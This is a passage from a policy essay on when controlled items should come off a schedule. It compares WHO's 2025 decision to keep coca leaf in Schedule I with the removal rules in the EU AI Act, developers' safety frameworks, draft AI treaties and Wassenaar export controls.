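The committee met in October 2025, after 91 countries had answered WHO's questionnaire. It relied on convertibility, not on any similarity between the leaf's effects and those of a listed drug. Under WHO's guidance, a substance is convertible if turning it into a controlled drug is easy enough, and the yield high enough, to be "practicable and profitable" for a clandestine manufacturer.

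WHO estimates that a hectare of coca produces about 4.2 tons of fresh leaves a year. A ton of leaves makes about 1.4 kilograms of cocaine base, and a kilogram of base makes about 0.9 kilograms of cocaine hydrochloride. A hectare can therefore supply about 5.3 kilograms of cocaine hydrochloride a year, and each kilogram takes about 800 kilograms of leaves. The committee found that making cocaine from the leaves needs no special expertise or equipment.

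The International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC), a network of reform groups, uses a similar ratio to argue that making cocaine is difficult. Its *WHO upholds coca leaf ban, defying evidence and ignoring Indigenous rights* (2025) stresses the complex processing and the "vast quantities of leaf" required. But the test under WHO's guidance is whether the process is practicable and profitable, and the size of the cocaine trade shows that it is.

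The committee's other reason was the growth of that trade. It cited a marked increase in coca cultivation and a 34 per cent rise in world cocaine production in 2023. A UNODC official told the Commission that production reached a record 3,708 tons that year, according to CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). The committee thought that reducing or removing controls on the leaf in those circumstances "could pose an especially serious risk to public health".

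WHO describes Schedule I in nearly the same words, as the schedule for substances whose liability to abuse is an especially serious risk. The committee instead applied those words to the effects of removing the control, so it could find that traditional use was not especially dangerous and still keep the leaf in the schedule.

### Why the Commission never voted

Under the 1961 convention, the Commission does not vote on a WHO recommendation to keep a drug in its current schedule, so WHO's advice was final, as Walsh and Jelsma had warned. Under the 1971 convention, 36 members of the Commission could have removed the coca leaf despite that advice.

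Some officials seem to have expected a vote anyway. The FDA's notice, published ten days before the Commission met in March 2026, referred to the outcome of a vote on whether coca leaf would remain in Schedule I. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair announced at the session that no scheduling action on coca was foreseen.

In April, WHO reported that the Commission had "confirmed" that the coca leaf needed to stay in Schedule I, although WHO explained in the same account that no vote was required. The Commission made no decision on coca. Indonesia and Ghana welcomed WHO's recommendation, and Colombia had objected to its reasoning in December, but most members never had to take a position, so nobody knows how a vote would have gone.

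IDPC suggested that governments could appeal the recommendation to ECOSOC, but the Commission had made no decision for ECOSOC to review.

The Commission has set up a panel of 19 independent experts to recommend ways of improving how governments carry out the drug treaties, ahead of a review in 2029. TNI's *Coca review denouement* (2026) asks the panel to examine the obstacles that the coca review revealed and calls for clearer criteria for plants, extracts and precursors. The panel can make recommendations but cannot change the coca leaf's listing.

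### Whether extraction counts as conversion

The critics' legal argument is that extracting cocaine from coca leaf is not conversion, because the leaf already contains the cocaine and solvents separate it without changing the molecule. Bolivia made this argument to the committee before it deliberated, according to CND Blog's *48th meeting of the WHO Expert Committee on Drug Dependence (ECDD)* (2025). The committee accepted the chemistry but considered that the process still met the definition of conversion in WHO's guidance.

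Jelsma and Walsh argue that the treaty uses "convertible" for precursors, substances that chemists turn into a drug by changing their molecular structure. The schedules contain only a few such substances, including thebaine, which comes from some opium poppies and can be made into morphine. The committee had never used ease of extraction as a reason to recommend listing khat, kratom, cannabis or poppy straw. The 1971 convention also lists psilocybin and mescaline but not the mushrooms and cacti that contain them.

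WHO's director for health products policy, Deus Mubangizi, answered some of these criticisms at a meeting in December 2025. According to CND Blog's *Side event* (2025), he said the convention does not define conversion chemically, so the word can cover any process that turns a substance into a controlled one. He also appealed to the "spirit" of the convention, which in his view is to control whatever people can easily change into something dangerous.

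There is a good practical argument for his reading. A trafficker earns the same from a kilogram of cocaine whether he extracts or synthesises it, so it would be odd for a treaty to control a starting material that requires a chemical reaction but ignore one that requires only solvents.

The critics, however, have the better case on the wording. Jelsma and Walsh point out that the sentence the committee relied on, about transforming a substance, comes from the official commentary on the treaty. The French and Spanish texts of the treaty use the equivalent of "transformable". The guidance therefore seems to repeat the old meaning, not extend it. The committee's best precedent is its own 1992 opinion on coca. WHO staff said the committee had legal advice from WHO, UNODC and the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors compliance with the drug treaties. Jelsma and Walsh report that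 WHO gave no further details of the legal reasoning.

### Whether removal would weaken control of cocaine

Even if extraction is not conversion, governments could have good reason to control the raw material for cocaine. Jelsma and Walsh reply that governments already control it under other treaty provisions. The 1961 convention has separate articles on growing coca, and the 1988 convention against drug trafficking covers cultivation for cocaine production. They argue that these duties would continue if coca leaf were removed from the schedules. Cocaine would also stay in Schedule I.

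They rely partly on Adolphe Lande, who wrote the official commentaries on the 1961 and 1971 conventions. Lande concluded in 1973 that if cannabis left the schedules, its production would remain under strict control but would no longer be limited to medical and scientific purposes. If the same applies to coca, a country could license farmers to grow it for food or drinks. ENCOD, a European network of drug reform groups, goes further in its *Oral and written statement submitted to 48th ECDD* (2025), arguing that effective removal is impossible without amending the treaty.

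The committee could reply that it matters a great deal what farmers are allowed to grow coca for. A larger legal crop would give traffickers more leaf to divert, and police who found a field would have to work out who was buying the harvest. Peru told the committee that most current cultivation already serves illicit purposes. Supporters of removal expect the opposite, because a regulated market could separate legal growers from traffickers and give farmers another source of income. The committee's published reasons do not estimate how large either effect would be.

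Jelsma and Walsh estimate that it would take about 700,000 bags of exported coca tea to make a kilogram of cocaine. The tea bags would cost almost 90,000 dollars at Colombian retail prices, while a kilogram of cocaine sells for around 20,000 dollars wholesale in Europe, so no trafficker would buy them for this purpose. But the calculation does not cover sacks of leaves bought from a farmer, which are much cheaper and closer to the laboratories.

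At the December meeting, a participant asked Mubangizi what evidence showed that listing the leaf prevented cocaine production, which had grown hugely in the 60 years since. He replied that the growth was a reason to strengthen controls: "We cannot drop it because we are not able to enforce it." The rise in production does not show whether the control works, since production might have risen further without it.

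To settle the question, WHO would need to know how much harm the listing prevents beyond what the other controls would prevent alone. Suppose traffickers make 3,700 tons of cocaine a year with the leaf listed and would make 3,750 tons if only the other controls applied. The listing then prevents the harm from 50 tons. If production would be the same without the listing, the listing prevents no harm.

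### Who bears the cost of the listing

In response to Indigenous peoples, WHO says they can continue traditional uses that national law permits. Mubangizi said that governments could recognise coca as a traditional medicine and declare the quantities they need. The United States similarly argued that most traditional uses are medical or industrial and therefore already lawful.

The critics consider this protection too weak. National exemptions do not help Andean migrants in Europe, who can face prosecution for bringing back coca products for their own use, or traders who take leaf across borders to Chile and Argentina. When Bolivia sought a treaty reservation to protect traditional use at home, the United States and several European Union members formally objected. The UN human rights office told the committee that prohibition had led to forced eradication and lost livelihoods, and asked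 it to base its review on human rights law.

Keeping coca leaf listed also hinders research. The committee found the evidence for its medical uses promising but too weak, and WHO asked for better studies. In March 2026, ENCOD's speaker complained that strict control prevents researchers from producing them. But the committee kept the leaf listed because it can be converted into cocaine, so better studies of its benefits might not change its status.

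### What a removal test should weigh

Much of the dispute comes from people applying different tests to the same evidence.

| What the test weighs | What would justify keeping the leaf listed | What the coca review established |
|---|---|---|
| The leaf alone | Abuse and ill effects like those of a listed drug | Limited harm from traditional use; the committee did not rely on this ground |
| The leaf and what people make from it | Easy and profitable production of a controlled drug | Satisfied, if extraction counts |
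| The net effect of listing it | Less harm with the listing than without it | No estimate |

Bolivia wanted the committee to judge the natural coca leaf separately from purified cocaine. That would be fair to people who chew the leaf, but as a general rule it would also delist precursors that are harmless until a chemist uses them. Judging an item by what people can make from it keeps those precursors listed and is fairly easy to apply, but such a listing may never end. New findings about the leaf's safety would make no difference, so the leaf would leave the schedule only if cocaine stopped being profitable or growers switched to varieties without it. The second possibility is conceivable, because wild relatives of the coca plant contain little or no cocaine.

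An AI model would raise the same problem if it were safe when released but users could cheaply retrain it for a dangerous task. A treaty's reviewers would miss the danger if they tested only the released model, but if they asked only whether someone could retrain it, they might never take any capable model off the list.

The net effect is the best test for items listed because of what people make from them. A committee that counts the harm from cocaine has no good reason to ignore the harm from controlling the coca leaf. The evidence is harder to get, but researchers could collect some of it. Bolivia already permits traditional use, for example, so they could estimate how much leaf from its legal market reaches traffickers.

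WHO's committee may not be the right body to make that judgement. Its 14 members were specialists in fields such as pharmacology and psychiatry, and Jelsma and Walsh report that WHO considered Indigenous rights outside the committee's mandate. The Commission could have considered those rights but had no opportunity to do so. A new treaty could avoid this by requiring a political vote whenever the scientific body finds an item harmless in itself but recommends keeping it listed for what people can make from it.

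## What existing AI rules and treaty proposals say about removal

No treaty in force in October 2026 appears to list AI capabilities, so governments have not yet faced the coca problem with AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) sets general duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but has no control schedule. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that many other international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

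In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The talks could lead to an agreement, but neither government appears to have proposed a list of controlled capabilities. Days after the announcement, six American companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

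The closest substitutes for a treaty schedule are researchers' draft treaties, AI developers' own lists, and the lists in the EU's AI Act, which bind companies across the Union.

### Deleting a use from the EU's high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The act allows these uses but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. The European Commission can change the annex by a delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the law gives it.

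To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls in an area the annex already covers and that it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. The risk must also be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To delete a use under Article 7(3), the Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. These conditions, like the details of Articles 51, 52 and 97 below, come from the act as adopted in 2024. The EU amended the act in July 2026, so the current wording may differ. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes.

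The two tests leave a gap between the risk needed to list a use and the risk at which it can be deleted. Suppose officials score the risk of every listed use at 8 out of 10 and treat anything above 3 as significant. If the risk of one use then fell to 5, it would no longer qualify for listing, but the Commission could not delete it. Removal is therefore harder than listing, although many of these uses do harm that governments can correct, which is not true of the loss of a species.

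Under the second condition, deleting a listed use lowers protection if the duties for that use prevent any harm that other laws would not. Read strictly, this would block a deletion that caused a little harm, even if it saved hospitals or schools a great deal of money. The Commission must consider a use's benefits when it judges whether the risk is significant, but the second condition does not provide for weighing those benefits against lost protection.

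The voting rule is more favourable to removal. When the Commission adopts a delegated act deleting a use, the act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. An objection needs a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority in the Council. Opponents of a deletion therefore have to win a vote to block it, whereas under CITES its supporters need a two-thirds majority. However, the Commission has no duty to start the process.

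Nobody has tested this procedure. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 7 applies only from 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III uses begin.

### What the EU relaxed in 2026

The EU has already relaxed parts of the AI Act without deleting any listed use. Its July 2026 amendments were the first since it adopted the act in 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months. They did not roll back anything already in force and increased the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site.

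According to the preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), compliance was more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, but not evidence that the listed uses had become safer.

The amendments also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product is high-risk. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only improves a machine's performance or convenience does not count. Because the definition depends on the provider's intent, it gives providers a reason to describe a product's purpose in a way that avoids the duties for high-risk systems.

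Another change lets the Commission limit particular duties where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must identify the overlap and may remove a duty only to the extent that another law replaces it. Critics of the coca listing made a similar argument about overlapping controls.

The two new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The preamble gives the widespread use of such systems as a reason for the ban. Under the preamble, companies may still develop the technical ability to generate images. If a system is not meant for abusive material but could foreseeably produce it, the provider may sell it only with reasonable and adequate safeguards, which should match the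 state of the art.

This works somewhat like snapback. The ban doesn't cover a provider with good safeguards, but if users learn to get around those safeguards and the provider fails to respond adequately, the ban can apply without a new vote. The condition is harder to enforce after a developer publishes a model's weights, and the preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable for the way a system was released.

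### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models with very advanced capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic computer calculations). Under Article 51(3), the Commission must change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient.

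The Commission can use this power to raise or lower the threshold, and the two conditions for deleting an Annex III use do not apply. It could therefore end the presumption for many models by raising the threshold, without finding that any of them was harmless. More efficient training is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch dangerous models, while growth in computing power is a reason to raise it if the aim is to catch only the most advanced ones. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

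The United States dropped a similar threshold without reviewing it. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (Scholefield et al.). President Trump revoked the whole order, including the reporting duty, in January 2025.

A company in the EU can also present evidence that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk when it notifies the Commission that the model has passed the threshold. If the Commission has instead designated the model by its own decision, Article 52(5) lets the company request a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model.

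Like Article 9 of the Rotterdam Convention, the requirement for new reasons can protect a decision that was wrong from the start. Still, the affected company can start the process itself, which none of the five treaties allows. No provider appears to have made such a request publicly.

### The duty to review the lists

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend Annex III and the list of prohibited practices, and to report its findings to Parliament and the Council, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Because this review is mandatory, it avoids the main weakness of the CITES reviews, their dependence on volunteers. The duty lasts as long as the Commission's delegated powers, which run for five years from August 2024 and then continue unless Parliament or the Council opposes an extension.

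The act also requires a broader report by August 2028 and every four years after that. On Annex III, this report must consider "extending existing area headings or adding new area headings", but it does not have to consider removing one. If the EU came to think that AI used in education, for instance, no longer needed its own heading, officials could raise this in the general evaluation of the act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as due by August 2029, but nobody would have a specific duty to do so.

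So far the only visible change to either list is the addition of two bans in the 2026 amendments. The preamble mentions the duty to keep prohibited practices under review when it introduces them.

### How developers have changed their own lists

A developer can change its list faster than any government because nobody else has to agree. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and sets safeguards against. The first version, from December 2023, tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and downgraded nuclear and radiological threats to a lighter research category.

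OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible way to cause harm, and tests must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

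OpenAI did not justify the removal with tests showing that its models were poor persuaders. In February 2025 it had rated GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Under the old framework, a "high" rating after safeguards would have barred release. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy specialist, told the magazine that OpenAI had ignored the danger to children and to people in authoritarian states.

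OpenAI uses the same criteria for adding and removing a capability, as supporters of a single test would want. But under the measurement criterion, a dangerous capability could leave the list because nobody has a good test for it. The last criterion can exclude harm that builds up slowly, however large it becomes. OpenAI could reasonably answer that the framework is meant for sudden catastrophes and that other rules suit persuasion better. But it does not appear to have published an assessment of persuasion against each criterion, which would make that answer stronger.

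In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The two categories are not identical, but the decisions suggest that companies can disagree about what belongs on a list even when they have much the same research available. A treaty that copied one company's list would also adopt that company's view of the list's purpose.

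Developers have also loosened their rules for what happens when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A competitor's decision can reduce the harm that one company prevents by holding back, but it doesn't make the capability less dangerous.

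### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed of these draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It proposes to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by capability, but argue that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The draft therefore bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those above 10²² FLOP and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence.

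The United States and China would form the council that governs the agreement, though the council could admit other members. A technical body could change the training thresholds and the limits on research, but any council member could veto the change. If waiting would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could make a change at once, but it would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

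Suppose researchers find a method that makes a run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴, and the head of the technical body lowers the ban's threshold to 10²³. If either of the two governments refuses to approve the change, the threshold returns to 10²⁴ after 30 days. Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, but the rule would also let either government end an urgent restriction by withholding its approval.

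The technical body could relax controls without ending the halt. It could exempt particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, again subject to a veto. It could also move research from "banned" to "controlled", which would make it lawful but monitored. Researchers and organisations could request such a change, but the body would not have to agree.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the halt:

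- Researchers who work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, have a record of solving such problems that goes back years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A cautious project under global monitoring carries out the development.

These conditions are in the draft's explanation, not its articles, and Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate. No article makes anyone responsible for judging whether the conditions are met. A government that wanted to resume development would therefore not know how long the record had to be or whose agreement counted as a consensus of experts. A conference every three years would review how the agreement was working, but only the council could amend it, by consensus, so one member's objection would keep the halt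 in place even if the conditions were met.

A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has different voting rules. Article XIV would let a majority of the council change definitions, which would make it easier both to tighten and to relax the controls. An amendment to the main text would need every party's acceptance, though if the council recommended it, it would pass unless a party rejected it within 90 days. Article IV would let two-thirds of the council exempt particular activities, and Article VIII contains a similar power to move research between the banned and controlled categories.

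### Proposals that leave out the way back

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), does allow its main ban, a moratorium on AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, to be lifted. A new international agency could lift it if the agency had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. The draft also calls for a review of the threshold at least once a year.

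The same agency would research how to control these systems, so it would be judging its own work. Lifting the threshold might also change less than it appears to, because a separate article bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of computing power, and the clause on lifting the moratorium does not mention that ban. Governments would probably have to amend the treaty before anyone could build the systems the agency had found safe.

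In March 2025 Scholefield and colleagues proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and revise it as research advanced. Developers above the threshold would have to undergo audits. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause its work.

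The recommendations do not explain how a pause would end. The institutes would have to find a model's risk acceptable, so a developer could presumably resume once they did. But the recommendations set no deadline for a second assessment and no rule for what happens if the British institute is satisfied and the American one is not. The treaty could require the institutes to reassess a model within a fixed time after the developer submits new evidence, and specify how many of them must agree.

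### Where the instruments fit among the five views

Most of these instruments combine features of more than one view. The table shows the nearest match for each.

| Instrument | Who can relax it | Test for relaxing it | Nearest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | No significant risk; no loss of overall protection | Removal harder than listing, plus yearly review |
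| AI Act: computing threshold | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state of the art | Same test in both directions |
| AI Act: ban on abusive images | No decision needed | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | Relaxation on conditions, with a form of snapback |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Five criteria | Same test in both directions |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Technical body or council, with a veto for each council member | None in the articles | Removal harder than listing |
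| Draft by Miotti | New international agency | "Compelling evidence" of safety | Removal harder than listing, plus yearly review |
| Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Implied: risk no longer unacceptable | Relaxation on conditions |

None of these rules or proposals makes ordinary controls expire unless someone renews them. The MIRI draft makes only emergency changes expire by default, so that the head of the technical body can't impose a lasting rule alone. The halt itself continues by default because Scher and colleagues think that ending it too early could lead to human extinction. Someone who considers that outcome very unlikely would have much less reason to accept a halt with no end date.

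## Whether a listing should lapse once a capability is widespread

If governments listed a dangerous AI capability, people could probably get it from uncontrolled sources within a year or so. Those who think the listing should then lapse argue that a control works only on people who cannot get the item elsewhere. Once anyone can download a model with the capability, a licence requirement stops few people who mean harm, while law-abiding hospitals, universities and security firms still apply for licences.

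This argument can apply even to a harmful capability, because it depends on how much harm the control prevents. WHO never estimated this for the coca leaf.

Suppose 200 people would misuse a capability if they could get it, and each would do a million dollars of damage a year. A control on it stops only those with no other source, and requires each lawful user to spend 2,000 dollars a year on licences and records.

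| Misusers with another source | Misusers the control stops | Damage prevented per year | Lawful users | Their yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | $190 million | 1,000 | $2 million |
| 50% | 100 | $100 million | 10,000 | $20 million |
| 95% | 10 | $10 million | 50,000 | $100 million |

In the last row, the control costs lawful users 100 million dollars and prevents 10 million dollars of damage. But it is still worth having in the middle row, where half of the misusers can already get the capability elsewhere. "Widespread" is therefore a poor test for removal unless the treaty specifies how widespread.

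### Faster computers under Wassenaar

The Wassenaar limit on computer speed is the longest-running example of governments relaxing controls on a common technology. The participating states raised the limit from 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to 6,500 around 2000, and then to 28,000, which the United States applied in March 2002 (Federal Register, 2002). After that change, a computer ten times as fast as the original limit was no longer controlled.

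In December 2005 the states also replaced the formula for measuring computer speed (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The computer industry had complained that the old measure, MTOPS, no longer reflected how the technology was changing (Congressional Research Service, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The states raised the limit under the new formula in 2009 (Bureau of Industry and Security) and again in 2011 and 2013 (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; Federal Register, 2014).

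The United States had a separate, higher limit for exports to countries such as China, India and Russia. In January 2002 the president announced a rise in that limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, and the official justification focused on how available such computers were. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics also complained that the government had not adequately explained what several of these changes meant for national security, while the industry maintained that the restrictions only hurt American companies. If the industry was right, the restrictions added almost nothing to national security. Officials could check part of that claim by counting foreign sellers, but they also needed to know what buyers would do with the computers.

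A rising limit suited the purpose of this control. According to GAO, the United States wanted to keep a military advantage in high-performance computers over potential adversaries. A computer no longer provides that advantage once those adversaries have it too. Some AI dangers don't fade as a capability spreads. If a model can help a novice make a deadly virus, the virus is just as deadly when many other models can give the same help.

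### Encryption on general sale

In December 1998 the Wassenaar states lifted controls on mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try, so key length is a rough measure of strength. According to a mailing-list post, *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries* (Taylor, 1998), officials described the remaining limit on stronger mass-market software as a public safety measure that would last two years before a review. Renewal may have required every member's consent, which would make the limit an early case of expiry by default.

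The states later dropped the key-length limit for these products, apparently at their meeting in December 2000. This effectively took mass-market encryption off the list, according to a June notice in the Federal Register (2002). When the United States eased its own rules in January 2000, it cited privacy, electronic commerce and new markets for American companies, and said the policy still supported law enforcement and national security. It did not claim that strong encryption had stopped hindering the police.

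After the change, a product's treatment depended more on how companies sold it than on how strong it was. An AI treaty that copied this rule would stop controlling any capability on general sale, however dangerous, so a company could escape the control by selling the capability widely enough.

### Caffeine in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) took caffeine off its prohibited list in January 2004. Until then, athletes could drink a few cups of coffee but broke the rules if their urine contained more than 12 micrograms of caffeine per millilitre. Laboratories tested 11,361 samples between 1993 and 2002 and found caffeine in 74 per cent of them, but only 16 samples were over the limit. The test could not reliably separate athletes who took caffeine to improve their performance from those who just drank coffee.

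Sharon (2003), in *Cold cures and caffeine taken off banned list*, reported that the change would spare athletes who drank coffee or cola from suspension, and quoted WADA's president, Dick Pound: "Let's be reasonable." WADA published no explanation on its website, according to Cyclingnews' *Caffeine to be restricted again?*

WADA's list committee reviewed caffeine and several other stimulants before recommending their removal (WADA 2003). WADA then moved caffeine to a programme that tracks substances outside the prohibited list "to detect patterns of misuse in sport" (*The 2004 Monitoring Program*). Among 4,633 samples from 2004, six were over the old limit, about the same share as before, and average concentrations fell. The limit had probably done little to hold down caffeine use, although one year of data can't rule out a later change in athletes' habits. Pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy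 that moved from the prohibited list to the monitoring programme at the same time, is now prohibited again, so a removal of this kind can be reversed.

WADA's list was not part of a treaty in 2004. Governments have since annexed a corresponding list to UNESCO's convention against doping in sport, so a similar removal today would also involve a treaty's control schedule.

### How fast AI capabilities spread

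The usual measure of how fast AI capabilities spread is the lag between the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the then-leading model was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier leading model.

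The true lag may be longer than the measured one. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. At that rate, a measured lag of four months could mean a true lag of nearly eight.

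A treaty would need figures for the particular capability it listed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

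AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests, so governments cannot use them to estimate how fast help with biological weapons would spread. The tests also don't show whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking skill that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3.

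The lag also changes too often to write into a treaty. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that, on a general index, the leading open-weight model was 64 days behind when its developer published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American open-weight model was 177 days behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could widen to nine months, because Chinese developers are losing access to advanced chips and find it harder to train on the outputs of Western models.

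Even nine months is short by treaty standards. CITES requires 150 days' notice for a proposal, which is longer than Epoch AI's four-month estimate. Governments meeting at a conference held every three years could be debating whether to list a capability that anyone could already download.

Not everyone can run the largest downloadable models yet, because they need expensive hardware, but that barrier tends to fall quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Price can matter as much as hardware. AISI compared the closed Claude Opus 4.5 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both solved every time, and calculated average costs of $12.50 and $0.28 respectively.

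### What happens to a computing threshold

Some AI rules, including the EU's, use training computation as a stand-in for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a capability can fall below a threshold without anyone deciding to remove it from control.

Suppose training efficiency improves threefold a year, and a dangerous capability first takes 10²⁵ operations to train. Three years later it takes one twenty-seventh as many, or about 3.7 × 10²³. The last column of the table shows a threshold that officials raise fourfold a year to keep pace with the largest training runs.

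| Years later | Operations needed for the capability | Fixed threshold | Rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

After one year, a developer can build the capability with a third of the computation that would trigger the fixed threshold. The rising threshold tracks only the frontier, and by the third year it is about 1,700 times the computation the capability needs.

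The growth rates in the table are assumptions, but Epoch AI's data include a real case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and that DeepSeek trained the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3.2 took a fifth of the computation but scores 146 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4 but would not cover DeepSeek-V3.2. Better training explains only part of the difference in scores, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also does extra computation while answering, which a training threshold doesn't count.

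Officials would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year to keep covering the original capability, and they would then catch many models that don't have it. Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, took 8.1 × 10²³ operations to train, more than twice the third-year figure in the table, and scores only 113. Officials can use computation to help decide which models to test, but not to determine whether a capability has spread.

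### When only the weaker version is common

Opponents of lapse point out that a capability may be widespread in a weak form but rare in a strong one. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, another open-weight model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). If a treaty listed "hacking ability" as a single item, its parties would have to choose between controlling models that anyone can download and lifting controls on the most dangerous ones.

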